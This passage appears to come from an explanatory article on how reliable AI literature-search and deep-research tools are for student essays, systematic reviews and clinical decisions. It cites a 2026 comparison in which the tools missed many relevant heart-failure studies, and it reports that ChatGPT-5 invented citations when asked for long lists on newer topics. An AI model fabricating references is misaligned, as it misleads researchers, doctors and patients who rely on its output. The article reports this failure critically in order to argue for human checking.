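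Beginners also have trouble judging a summary by reading it. *Deep Research Agents*, an article about medical AI, describes a review by OpenAI's deep research agent that non-experts could hardly distinguish from one written by a person. Students who can do an ordinary search can compare such a text with what they find themselves, so Tay's advice is reasonable for a first research essay even though the tools have improved.

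Checking a random sample is not enough for a systematic review, because one missing trial or wrong number can change the pooled result. The team should run conventional database searches and use AI to look for additional studies. Featherstone concludes that AI search tools are more likely to complement the usual methods than to replace them. People should also check every inclusion decision and extracted number that affects the result, unless the team has tested the tool well enough on similar material to justify checking fewer.

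A doctor making a clinical decision can use a generated summary to find evidence but shouldn't base treatment on it. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite and PubMed on four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. Together, the tools missed 26 of the 59 studies included in systematic reviews on these questions. The team looked at no more than ten results per query, so longer searches might have found more. In a separate test, ChatGPT-5 invented citations when asked for long lists on newer topics.

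The missing studies matter because doctors use this evidence to decide which patients should get a device and which device to use. A doctor should start with a current guideline or systematic review and use the AI tool to look for newer trials. Before changing a patient's treatment, the doctor should read the full papers and check that the study population, dose or device, outcomes and harms apply to that patient. A patient who finds a promising claim in a summary can take the cited paper to a doctor, but shouldn't start or stop a medicine based on the summary alone.
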